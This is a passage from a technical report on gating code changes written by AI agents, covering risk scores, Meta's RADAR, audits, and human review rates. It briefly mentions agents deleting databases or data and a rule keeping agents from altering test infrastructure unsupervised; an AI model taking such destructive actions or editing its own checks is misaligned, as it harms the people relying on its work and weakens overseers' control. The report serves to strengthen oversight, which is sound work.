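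Incident reports are also a poor basis for estimating recall. When a gate stops a bad deletion, usually no incident occurs, so nobody files a report. Kumar and colleagues note that sources seldom mention controls that worked. A collection of incident reports therefore includes the gates' misses but few of their successes, which makes gates look less effective than they are.

Which incidents become public depends on who chooses to publish. Of the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involve real harm. The share rises to 40% when records from the ten websites that supplied the most are excluded. Some publishers, including Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, also have a commercial interest.

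The growth in reports is just as hard to interpret. ROGUE-AI's catalogue contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more and journalists paid more attention. Without a count of all agent sessions, the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reports can also blame the wrong party. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error. The original sources contradicted this incident and one other in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Another 76 of the catalogue's 253 incidents needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name.

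Replication only partly solves this problem. If a model wipes a rebuilt database only when the hazard is present, the reported cause can produce the harm. The original loss could still have happened another way, and only the company's own logs could show whether it did.

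## Combining the signals into a gate

No single signal would have caught all the failures in those reports, so a team has to combine several. The gate can apply hard rules, where any match sends the change to a person, or it can add up many features into a score and flag every change above a threshold.

### When to use a rule and when to use a score

Nothing else about a change can cancel a hard rule, whereas the features in a score can offset one another. A common kind of score is the logistic regression, which estimates the chance that a change is bad as

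*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature, such as the number of files, and each *b* is a weight that the team fits to its past changes.

The two-line migration that drops a column of delivery notes would get a low score because it is small and touches only one file. The team could add a feature for dropped columns, but if its records contain no such migration that went wrong, fitting would give the feature a weight that makes these migrations look safer than other changes.

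Hard rules suit signals of this kind because the signals indicate how much damage a fault could do, not how likely a fault is. Under the expected-cost rule, a large enough loss justifies a review even when *p*, the probability of a fault, is tiny.

Size, spread and file history are better combined into a score, because they indicate how likely a problem is, each is weak alone, and none has a natural cut-off. If a team used five independent signals as separate rules, and each rule flagged 10% of changes, together they would flag 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. They would flag a change that barely crossed one limit but not one that fell just short of all five. A score ranks the changes, so the team can choose what share to review.

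Rules can also approve an action. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's automatic mode, fixed rules allow most actions, and a model then checks the rest. The built-in list covers tools that can't modify anything, such as those that read and search files. Users can add their own allow rules, but automatic mode drops any that are known to let arbitrary code run, such as a rule allowing all command-line commands, because a single broad rule would let dangerous commands skip the model's check.

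### How Meta moved from path rules to a score

Meta has tried both methods on the same problem. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company changed its code freezes. At first, Meta blocked every change during busy periods. Engineers objected that this stopped harmless work, such as edits to internal tools. Managers then appointed an expert for each area to list the paths where changes seemed most likely to cause an outage. Meta blocked changes to those paths or required engineers to justify them.

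Mockus and colleagues compared the experts' lists with two logistic regressions on past changes. Each method held back the same share of changes, 27.3%:

| Method | Incident-causing changes caught |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.3% |
| Paths chosen by experts | 38% |
| Risk of the riskiest file | 56% |
| Risk of the whole change | 60.8% |

The file model uses five features: whether an earlier change to the file had caused an incident, how often the file had changed, its length, its test coverage, and whether it belongs to a core service. The other model adds features of the change, such as the number of files it touches and the author's experience with them.

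The experts did only modestly better than chance. However, Meta had asked them to judge likelihood, a task suited to a score, so the result isn't evidence against rules for workflows or destructive migrations. The file model did at least as well as the more elaborate model when Meta held back up to 20% of changes, because a small fraction of files is involved in most incidents. A team that can't build a full model could start by listing the files that have caused incidents before.

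Some of the fitted weights were awkward to use. More reviewers and more test coverage raised a change's predicted risk, probably because engineers already take extra care with dangerous code. Meta couldn't tell its engineers to test less to lower a score. The score also rose during a review as more people joined. Mockus and colleagues replaced such features with closely correlated ones that suggested a sensible response. They could also use the expected number of reviewers instead of the current number.

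The threshold was set by running the model on three to six months of past changes and finding the predicted probability exceeded by the share of changes the gate should hold back. For a gate that holds back 20%, the threshold is the probability exceeded by only the riskiest fifth of those changes.

Meta used the file model during three days of very heavy traffic in July 2023 and held back 26% of changes. Engineers landed about a third of those by giving an approved reason, which left 17% of all changes waiting until the period ended. No incidents occurred. For the following winter holidays, Meta switched to the model of whole changes and held back 16%. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes landed and there were 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds. Meta's products, tests and traffic may also have changed between the two winters, so the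 model may not account for all of the improvement.

### The Diff Risk Score from 2024 to 2026

Meta calls its prediction the Diff Risk Score. In their 2024 paper, Abreu and colleagues tested whether language models could improve on the logistic regression. The regression used the dozen or so structural and historical features that the first section describes. The language models received only the title of the change, the author's test plan and the edited code. This table shows how many of the incident-causing changes each model caught:

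| Model | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a smaller language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, fine-tuned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, not fine-tuned for risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

iDiffLlama, which Meta had already trained on past code changes, did worse than the regression until the researchers also trained it on examples of which changes had caused incidents. It then did better than a model more than twice its size that had been trained on less of Meta's change history.

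Reading the code helped more when the review budget was small. With 10% of changes held back, the best language model caught 129 of the 305 incident-causing changes and the regression caught 85. With 50% held back, they caught 270 and 258. A team that can hold back half its changes therefore loses little by using structural features alone, but a team with a small budget loses a lot. The result held in a second part of Meta, where the language model caught 39.4% of incident-causing changes at the 10% level and a regression caught 26.3%. Abreu and colleagues also added the language model's score to the regression as a feature, since the structural features remained useful.

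By 2026, Adams and colleagues had described a stronger score. Their example is a gate that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. They don't report the test behind this figure, so it isn't strictly comparable with the table. If 0.17% of changes still caused incidents, this gate would raise about 99 flags for each correct one, compared with 213 for the 2023 regression.

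About 20 tools at Meta now use the score, including one that suggests reviewers for risky changes. Meta says that during a partner event in 2024, the score let engineers land more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with "minimal production impact". Low-scoring changes still carry some risk. At the rates in the 2024 paper, 10,000 changes from the safest half would cause about four severe incidents.

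The score was also built mainly for code. In 2025 Meta described its models for configuration changes as less mature, although these changes cause a large share of its incidents. A team that copies this approach would still need a path rule to catch changes to workflows and deployment settings.

### RADAR, layer by layer

RADAR combines rules with the Diff Risk Score to let low-risk changes merge without the usual human review. Meta built it because reviewers could no longer keep up with the amount of code. In one year, the average number of lines per change landed by people grew by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, so each developer was producing roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

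A change from an agent has to pass these layers, and most failures send it to a person:

1. RADAR identifies the source. Many agent changes come from RACER, a Meta tool in which an agent follows a "runbook", a prepared prompt for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.
2. It excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and code that needs an additional review. It also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents, and those with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents don't alter the test infrastructure unsupervised.
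3. A runbook needs a good record over the past 60 days: no incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed changes.
4. The Diff Risk Score must be low enough. The usual limit is P20, which admits only the safest 20% of changes, but trusted runbooks get P50.
5. A language model reads the code. Every edit must fit a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and the model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Any sign of a bug or security flaw disqualifies the change.
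6. Deterministic checks, such as automated builds and tests, must give acceptable results.
7. A daily cap limits each runbook to between 10 and 2,000 changes.
8. The change lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Not every source of changes goes through all eight. Some tools use no language model and make the same mechanical edit everywhere, such as replacing an old function name. Meta vets such a tool once and then accepts its changes without scoring or reading each one.

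People's changes face a stricter default limit, P5, though they need no 60-day record. The limit is stricter because a runbook repeats one narrow task, while a person's change could do anything. When a person's change passes, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reads it later. Further checks determine whether the change can skip the later reading too.

Each organisation within Meta can adjust the limits. One organisation effectively skips the risk score for agents and relies on the language model's review, so RADAR's overall results don't come from a single fixed gate.

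The 60-day record is a good idea, but it is weak evidence for runbooks that make few changes. A runbook capped at 10 changes a day can land at most 600 in 60 days. If none of them causes an incident, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the true incident rate is below 0.5%, which is three times the average for all changes in the 2024 paper. The team would need about 1,800 changes without an incident to show that the runbook is safer than average. Reverts and rejections are more common than incidents, so they reveal a bad runbook sooner.

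Other projects have since built similar gates. In May, the open-source machine-learning project PyTorch (2026) announced a version of RADAR that approves only changes written by maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the affected files. PyTorch says that RADAR depends on trusting the author, and anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. The tool, called GreenLight, was in use by November, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

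GitHub has made automatic approval more widely available. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that Copilot can now approve changes as well as comment on them. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes another gate that combines a score with hard rules. At Anthropic, a classifier decides whether each change to Claude Code needs approval from two people, one or none, and some paths always need a person.

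### What RADAR's results measure

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. This shows such a gate can work at a very large scale. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had one third of the revert rate and one fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. These ratios don't measure how much RADAR improved safety, because Meta selected its changes for low risk.

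The best model in the 2024 paper placed 88.5% of the incident-causing changes in the riskier half and 11.5% in the safer half. Through selection alone, changes in the safer half would therefore have about one eighth of the incident rate of the others. The rest of the gap could come from RADAR's stricter limits, an improved score, the exclusion of sensitive code, or the language model's review. The published figures don't separate these effects. Selection also affects the revert ratio, since a runbook needs a low revert rate to qualify.

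The way Adams and colleagues count changes may widen the gap. They divide by all reviewed changes, but RADAR landed only 62% of those, and a change that never lands can't cause an incident. If none of the remaining 38% landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, making the incident ratio about one in 31 and the revert ratio just over a half. Some of them probably landed after a person had read them, so the true ratios should lie between these and the reported ones, provided the comparison group contains only landed changes.

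The evidence on loosening the gate is weaker still. Meta raised one risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automatic approvals without reducing safety. But they report the approval rate only after the limit was raised (60.31%), and their incident and revert ratios pool all code changes from before and after. To judge the new limit, a team would need the incident rate for the newly admitted code changes alone, because the safer ones that the old limit already admitted would hide any increase. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign code changes at random and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

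According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be literally true because no duration can fall by more than 100%. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets this as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%. Either would be a large reduction, though part of it may be because RADAR's changes are simpler.

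A randomized trial would answer most of these questions. Meta could send a random few percent of the changes that pass every layer to a human reviewer, then compare their outcomes with those of the rest. It has already run a trial on high-risk changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% to either the normal process or one with an extra recommended reviewer.

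### One change through a small gate

A small team can combine rules and a score without building anything like RADAR. In this invented example, an agent adds gift cards to an online shop:

| Files | Lines added | Lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 9 application files | 260 | 30 |
| 3 test files | 120 | 0 |
| .github/workflows/deploy.yml | 6 | 1 |
| migrations/0042_gift_cards.sql | 34 | 0 |
| **Total: 14 files** | **420** | **31** |

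The gate begins with its rules, and one match is enough to hold the change:

| Rule | Approver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a workflow or the gate's own settings | Release team | Match: deploy.yml |
| Adds a credential or widens permissions | Security team | No match |
| Adds a dependency | Security team | No match |
| Has a migration that removes data | Data team | No match: it creates a table and adds a column |
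| Deletes a test but keeps the code it tested | Owner of that code | No match |

It then calculates the score, even though a rule has already matched, because a high score would mean that someone should read the whole change. The team has fitted a logistic regression to predict whether a change will need a revert or an urgent fix within 30 days:

| Term | This change | Added to *z* |
|---|---|---|
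| Starting value | | −7.00 |
| 0.4 × ln(1 + churn) | 451 lines | +2.45 |
| 0.5 × ln(1 + files) | 14 files | +1.35 |
| 1.5 if a touched file has caused an incident | No | 0 |
| 0.8 if it touches a critical service | Yes, the checkout | +0.80 |
| ***z*** | | **−2.40** |

This gives *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(2.40)), or 8.3%. The team can read a tenth of its changes in full, and the riskiest tenth over the past three months scored above 12%, so the score doesn't flag this change.

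The change waits for the release team, but only because of deploy.yml. The gate names that file in its request, so the approver can concentrate on 7 altered lines instead of 451. If the team wanted every flag to trigger a full reading, the same rule would cost far more. Small differences in the change would lead to other decisions:

| Version of the change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 8.3% | Release team approves deploy.yml |
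| The migration also drops a column | 8.3% | Release team and data team both approve |
| No workflow edit | 8.0% | Merges if the automatic checks pass |
| No workflow edit, but a touched file has caused an incident | 28% | A reviewer reads the whole change |

For simplicity, the second row ignores the extra line that drops the column, which would barely affect the score. A single line therefore brings in a second team without noticeably raising the regression's risk score.

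The gate also has to handle missing information. When the language model at Meta didn't return a score in time, Abreu and colleagues filled in the average. That is reasonable for one feature among many, but an average value wouldn't trigger review under most thresholds. If a rule's check fails to run, for instance because the gate can't read the migration, the safe choice is to treat the rule as matched.

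A team can use the same rules to decide which automatic reviewers to run. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes separate AI reviewers for migrations, workflows and dependencies, each of which skips changes that contain nothing for it to check. In the example, only the workflow and migration reviewers would run.

### Calibration and audits

The weights and the 12% threshold are based on the team's past changes, so the team has to keep checking them. For every change, it should log the features, the score, any matching rules, the decision, and which agent and model wrote the code, then later add any revert, urgent fix or incident. The log should keep each feature's value at the time of the decision, because later values can reveal the outcome. For example, if a change causes an incident, the file's count of past incidents goes up.

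The log also needs to include faults that reviewers find. If a reviewer catches a bug and the agent fixes it before merging, a team that records only what happens after merging would label the change as good. Retraining the model on such labels would teach it that the changes most in need of review are safe.

The next check is whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Of the changes that scored around 8%, about 8% should have turned out bad. Raw scores often fail this test because of how researchers train their models. Abreu and colleagues discarded or repeated examples until there were five clean changes for each one that had caused an incident, whereas the real ratio in their test data was nearly 600 to one. A model that gave perfectly accurate probabilities for the training mix would need a correction to its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

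real odds = model's odds × 5 / 593

A score of 50% means odds of 1, so the real odds are about 0.0084 and the real chance is about 0.8%. This correction doesn't change the ranking, so a team that just reads the top 10% can ignore it, but a team that uses the expected-cost rule without it would overestimate the value of such a review by a factor of about sixty.

Logs alone can't show how many bad changes the gate lets through, because some faults stay hidden for months. A team can estimate the number by having people review a random sample of unflagged changes. Suppose the gate passes 2,000 changes a month and reviewers read 60 of them, finding faults in three. That is 5%, which implies about 100 faulty changes among the 2,000. If reviewers found 80 faulty changes among the flagged ones, then

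estimated recall = 80 / (80 + 100) = 44%

The sample is small, though. Finding three faults in 60 changes is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 14%, so the recall could be between 22% and 79%. Several months of audits would narrow this range. The estimate holds even if reviewers miss some faults, as long as they miss the same share in both groups. That is more likely if they don't know which changes the gate flagged. The audits may also discourage attempts to evade the gate.

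Audits work for ordinary faults but not for severe incidents, which are too rare. In the 2024 paper, about one in 2,600 changes in the safest half caused an incident, so a team that read 60 a month would wait more than three years on average to find one. Many teams also report success too early for the same reason. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, reports no production incidents after AI had approved 500 changes at the software company Customer.io. Even if those changes had not been selected for safety and had caused incidents at Meta's average rate of 0.17%, there would have been a 43% chance of seeing none.

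Teams should watch totals as well as rates. Anthropic's Claude Code team tracks how many people approve each change and how long it waits for them, and requires that reverts and incidents not rise. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would still have risen by 20%. The lower rate is a good sign, but it doesn't show how well the gate performed, because the coding models and other checks may also have improved over those months.

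If a team sets its threshold as a percentage, reviewers also get more flags as the number of changes grows. According to Wang, daily changes landing in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. A gate that flagged 10% of them would have gone from about 250 flags a day to more than 3,000. To stay at 250, it could flag only about 0.8% of changes, and its recall would fall. The team would have to find more reviewers, improve the score or accept more misses. It should make that choice openly instead of letting a queue build up.

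Retraining keeps the weights up to date. Abreu and colleagues trained on changes up to May 2023 and tested on changes from July to early October. Their results show that a model can still be useful a few months later, though they warn that it may get worse as development changes. Agents can change faster, because replacing an agent's underlying model can alter the size and style of all its changes at once. RADAR keeps its 60-day records by runbook, and Adams and colleagues don't describe restarting them when the model behind a runbook changes. A team that copies the idea should restart the record with each new model, use a stricter limit such as P20 at first, and audit a larger share of that model's changes until it has enough outcomes to retrain the score.

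## Whether the review that follows a flag catches the problem

A gate prevents harm only if it flags a bad change and the reviewer then notices what is wrong. The share of bad changes that a team stops is therefore

share stopped = recall × *c*

where *c* is again the chance that a reviewer catches the problem. If a gate flags 80% of bad changes and reviewers catch three problems in ten, the team stops 24% of them. The recall figures for Meta's models don't include this second step, because they count a change as caught once the gate holds it back.

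### What reviewers comment on

Most research on how well people review code predates agents. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites a study by Beller and colleagues in which 75% of review comments concerned maintainability, such as naming and structure, and 25% concerned how the code functions. It also cites a finding that reviewers of defective files often discussed maintainability instead of function. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that only about 1% of comments address security.

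These shares describe what reviewers wrote, so they can't be used as estimates of *c*. Suppose reviewers leave 100 comments, and 25 of them identify real faults. The reviewers caught 83% of the faults if the code contained 30, but only 10% if it contained 250. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know how many faults the reviewers missed.

### Whether reviewed code has fewer defects later

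In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether review affected how many bugs remained. They examined four releases of three open-source projects (Qt, VTK and ITK), all written by people, and counted the bugs that developers fixed in each directory within six months of a release. They then fitted regressions that controlled for the directory's size, complexity, past defects and authorship.

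Directories where few changes were reviewed contained an estimated up to two additional defects, and those where reviewers took little part, for example by approving changes without discussion, contained up to five. However, the share of changes reviewed helped to explain defects in only two of the four releases. In the two Qt releases, reviewers had covered 98% and 96% of changes, which left little variation to learn from.

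The result has not held up well. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reran the analysis on the Qt data and repeated it on Google Chrome. Many of the measures are correlated, so researchers have to drop some before fitting a model, and the apparent effect of review depended on which ones they dropped. Models without review measures fitted as well or better. A second method, which maps how the measures depend on one another, found no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

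Review may still help. Teams may assign more reviewers to code they already consider dangerous, as Meta's engineers seem to do, which would hide the benefit. Researchers could separate the two effects by assigning reviewers at random, but neither study did. Both also measured whole directories, so they can't show how often a reviewer catches the fault in one flagged change.

### Why large changes are harder to check

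Krutauz and colleagues count a review as rushed if the reviewer covers more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the 451-line gift-card change in the previous section would take two and a quarter hours, and a 4,000-line change would take 20 hours. The limit is a convention, and neither their study nor the earlier one measures how many faults people miss when they read faster.

The loss could be severe. Suppose a reviewer has one hour for a 2,000-line change, reads 200 lines properly and skims the rest without noticing anything. If the fault is equally likely to be in any line, the reviewer has a 10% chance of reaching it. The reviewer could read every line of a 200-line change in the same hour. For changes too long to read properly in the time available, *c* is inversely proportional to the size of the change, unless the reviewer has a way to tell which lines matter.

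### Who reviews agents' changes

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted recorded reviews of the agent changes in AIDev, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. They also compared agents' and people's changes in repositories that contained both:

| Recorded reviewers | All agent changes | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
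|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Automated only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Automated and human | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Human only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| **Number of changes** | **33,596** | **9,616** | **5,574** |

In the shared repositories, which give a fairer comparison than the first column, a person reviewed 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's. In the first column, 84% of agents' changes have no recorded human reviewer. Much of the difference there seems to come from which projects use agents heavily and how those projects work, rather than from people ignoring agents' work.

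Reviews of agents' changes differed from reviews of human changes. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on human changes. Without these and other automation commands, Duma and colleagues' figures work out to an average of 0.43 human comments per agent change and 0.74 per human change. These averages still count remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they overstate how much people evaluated the changes.

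*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a wider gap, with 50.2% of agents' changes receiving no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. When someone did examine an agent's change, it was most often only the person who had started the agent. Whether that counts as independent review is debatable. That person didn't write the code and may read it with fresh eyes, but they wrote the request, so they are poorly placed to notice if the request was wrong.

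None of these counts include reading that leaves no record, such as a Codex user's inspection before opening a pull request, or measure how closely anyone read. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly objects that studies of repositories offer limited insight into how individual reviewers assess agents' changes.

### What automated reviewers miss

Automated tools are the only recorded reviewers of many changes, so it matters whether they find the problems a person would. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. It also rated the tools' comments on 98 of the unmerged pull requests. In 60% of those, at most 30% of the comments contained anything useful.

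Merge rates are weak evidence of whether review catches problems, because a maintainer who doesn't want a change may never open it, which leaves the automated tool as its only reviewer. The sample of comments also comes only from changes that failed to merge.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) ran a more direct test on agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md. They collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files and checked each one against the author's later edits, the discussion and the facts. They gave Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code the repository as it stood at the time and asked each to review the change. The agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the reviewers' concerns. They tended to miss content that was untrue, out of date or unnecessary.

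The test gave the agents no credit for valid problems that people had overlooked, so it measures agreement with human reviewers more than how many problems the agents found. The researchers also turned off web access, which makes some outdated facts hard to spot, and newer models may do better. Instruction files are unusually hard to review because no test can show that a sentence is wrong. Still, the result is a good reason to require a person's approval for these files, even when an automated reviewer has found nothing.

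People often failed to provide that check. Of the 2,870 instruction-file changes that Yang and colleagues collected, 71.9% received no substantive review from anyone. Of the human reviews, 18.9% were approvals without any evaluation. The researchers left out changes with no comments from anyone but the author, so the share without substantive review may be higher in practice.

An agent can also submit an approval through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agent sessions submitted 88 reviews of engineers' changes through the lead's account. One engineer described personally checking an agent's findings before deciding, but the platform recorded only the final approval. Reviewers asked for alterations on 12 of 442 changes (2.7%) before the company introduced a merge gate and on 18 of 344 (5.2%) afterward. A difference that large would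 arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the gate made people more critical.

### Who pays for the extra reading

When people do discuss agents' code, they seem to need slightly more rounds of review. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which Zhong and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more faults, that the code had more faults to find, or that the agent misunderstood the feedback.

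The larger burden comes from volume. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 77.8% of respondents said that more changes needed review since agents' work became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers use "reviewability debt" to mean the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves out and a reviewer has to supply. These are self-reports from people who chose to answer, but they fit the findings of Baltes and colleagues, whom the researchers cite. That team analysed 1,154 online posts about low-quality AI content and identified friction in review as one of three main themes.

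Open-source projects have begun to shift this burden back to contributors. Hora and Robbes, also cited in the survey, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories they examined. About three quarters of the policies required human involvement in a contribution, and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A company can do the same by sending a flagged change back for a test result or an explanation before asking a reviewer to read it.

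### When there are too many flags

Many engineers believe that people stop paying attention after approving many requests in a row. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues this in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The claim is plausible, but it's an experienced engineer's opinion, and direct measurements in code review are hard to find. Yang and colleagues cite older studies in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had only a "looks good to me"-style approval. These figures show that shallow review was common before agents, but not whether attention fell as the number of requests grew.

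If only 5% of the changes a gate flags have problems, a perfect reviewer will approve the other 95%, so a high approval rate is not evidence of inattention.

A small loss of attention can nevertheless cancel out the whole benefit of a gate. In this invented example, a gate raises 500 flags a month, and 25 of the flagged changes are bad. Each review costs $60 and each bad change that gets through costs $4,000. The riskier half of the flags, by score, contains 18 of the 25 bad changes. The table shows the losses that reviewers prevent minus the cost of the reviews:

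| Flags reviewed | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Riskier 250 | +$28,200 | +$6,600 |
| Other 250 | +$1,800 | −$6,600 |

With a *c* of 60%, reviewers catch 15 of the 25 bad changes, which prevents $60,000 in losses for $30,000 of reviewing. If *c* falls to 30%, the prevented losses halve to $30,000 but the reviews still cost $30,000, so the team gains nothing. The break-even precision for a flag, *R* / (*L* × *c*), doubles from 2.5% to 5%. The less risky half of the flags has a precision of 2.8%, so reviewing them would lose money.

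The team should then stop raising those 250 flags, even if reviewers pay no more attention to the flags that remain. If the shorter queue also restores *c* to 60%, reviewers would catch about 11 bad changes among 250 flags, compared with 7 or 8 among 500, and the team would still save money. This applies to flags from a score. A team shouldn't drop a rule for irreversible deletions to shorten a queue, because one mistake there would cost far more than $4,000.

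A team can test whether volume is lowering *c* by planting known faults in changes it has blocked from merging, then comparing the share of faults that reviewers catch in quiet and busy weeks. Detecting a fall from 60% to 30% would take about 40 planted faults in each group. Smaller effects would take many more, so a small team may only be able to detect a large drop.

### Amazon's rules: who wrote the change or what it touches

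In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, says the newspaper attributed the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon calls the reports "false" and denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI tools.

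Other reports describe a different policy. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes this as a 90-day programme for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, those that can directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems in an approval tool, pass automated reliability checks and get two people to review the change.

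The sign-off rule depends on who wrote the change and how, while the Tier-1 rule depends on what the change touches. The outages show how much this difference can matter. According to NDTV, an outage on 2 March led to about 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of its causes. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the engineer involved followed bad advice a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

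If both accounts are right, a rule for AI-assisted changes would not have covered the outage that lost over fifty times as many orders as the other. It might not have covered the other outage either, since Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and an engineer who only asked an AI for advice might not label the change "AI-assisted". If both outages involved Tier-1 systems, a rule for critical systems would have covered them, but the deployment tools would have had to enforce it, because the second change bypassed a required process.

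There is still a reasonable case for the sign-off rule. Agents let inexperienced engineers produce code they couldn't have written and may not be able to judge. A serious bug can also be in an ordinary file that no path rule protects, and a senior colleague may know that the whole approach is wrong. But that colleague gets no guidance from the rule on where to look, and applying the rule depends on knowing how someone wrote the code. As more engineers use agents, the rule would also flag most of the junior staff's work, and the reviews would fall to the people with the least time. A senior engineer could make the same mistake with the same tool and get no extra review.

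A path rule applies equally to everyone and doesn't require anyone to declare AI use. It also fits the expected-cost rule better, because the system a change touches largely determines the loss *L*. But someone has to keep the list of critical systems up to date, and the rule flags many harmless edits to those systems.

Most teams would probably do best to require approval for every change to certain paths, and to adjust the score's threshold for other changes based on the author's or agent's record. RADAR similarly uses records when it gives trusted runbooks a looser limit.

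Requiring two reviewers also helps less than it may appear. If each has a 30% chance of catching a problem and they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If the second reviewer relaxes because the first has approved, or both overlook the same kind of fault, the chance could be barely above 30%, for twice the reviewing time.

### What to include in a flag

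A request labelled only "high risk" leaves the reviewer to work out what might be wrong. Here is a more useful request for the invented migration that drops a column of delivery notes:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Signal | The migration removes data (DROP COLUMN) |
| Location | The two lines of the migration script that drop the column |
| Planned effect | Deletes the notes of 60,000 customers from the live database |
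| Recovery | The last backup ran at 2 a.m.; later notes would be lost |
| Approver | Data team |
| Question | Does any program or courier still use these notes? |

Reviewers can easily overlook the dangerous part of a mixed change. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of instruction-file changes also altered other files, typically four. In 949 of their 2,870 cases, a person or an automated tool reviewed the pull request but did not address the instruction file. A flag that names the file and the lines would make this oversight less likely. It also gives reviewers less to read, which lowers *R*.

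A score is harder to explain because no single line accounts for it, but the gate can list the features that raised it most. If the gift-card change scored 28% because one of its files had caused an incident, the flag should link to that incident's report so the reviewer can check whether the same failure could happen again.

Reading the diff is often not enough to catch the problem. An engineer in *Who Approved This?* reported that review helped when it included testing the change "against something outside the diff, like boundary values", but added little when it meant only reading the diff. Another engineer ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the pipeline. A gate can attach some of this evidence automatically, such as the list of resources that Terraform would delete, the permissions before and after an edit, or the number of rows in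 a table that a migration would drop.

**The request should go to someone who knows the affected system.** *On The Effect Of Code Review On Code Smells* (2019) cites earlier research on human-written code in which greater reviewer participation and expertise were associated with fewer defects. Krutauz and colleagues' results caution against treating that link as proof, but expertise has a more obvious value here, because someone outside the data team may have no way of knowing that couriers still read the delivery notes. A team should name at least two possible approvers for each system so that requests don't pile up waiting for one expert.

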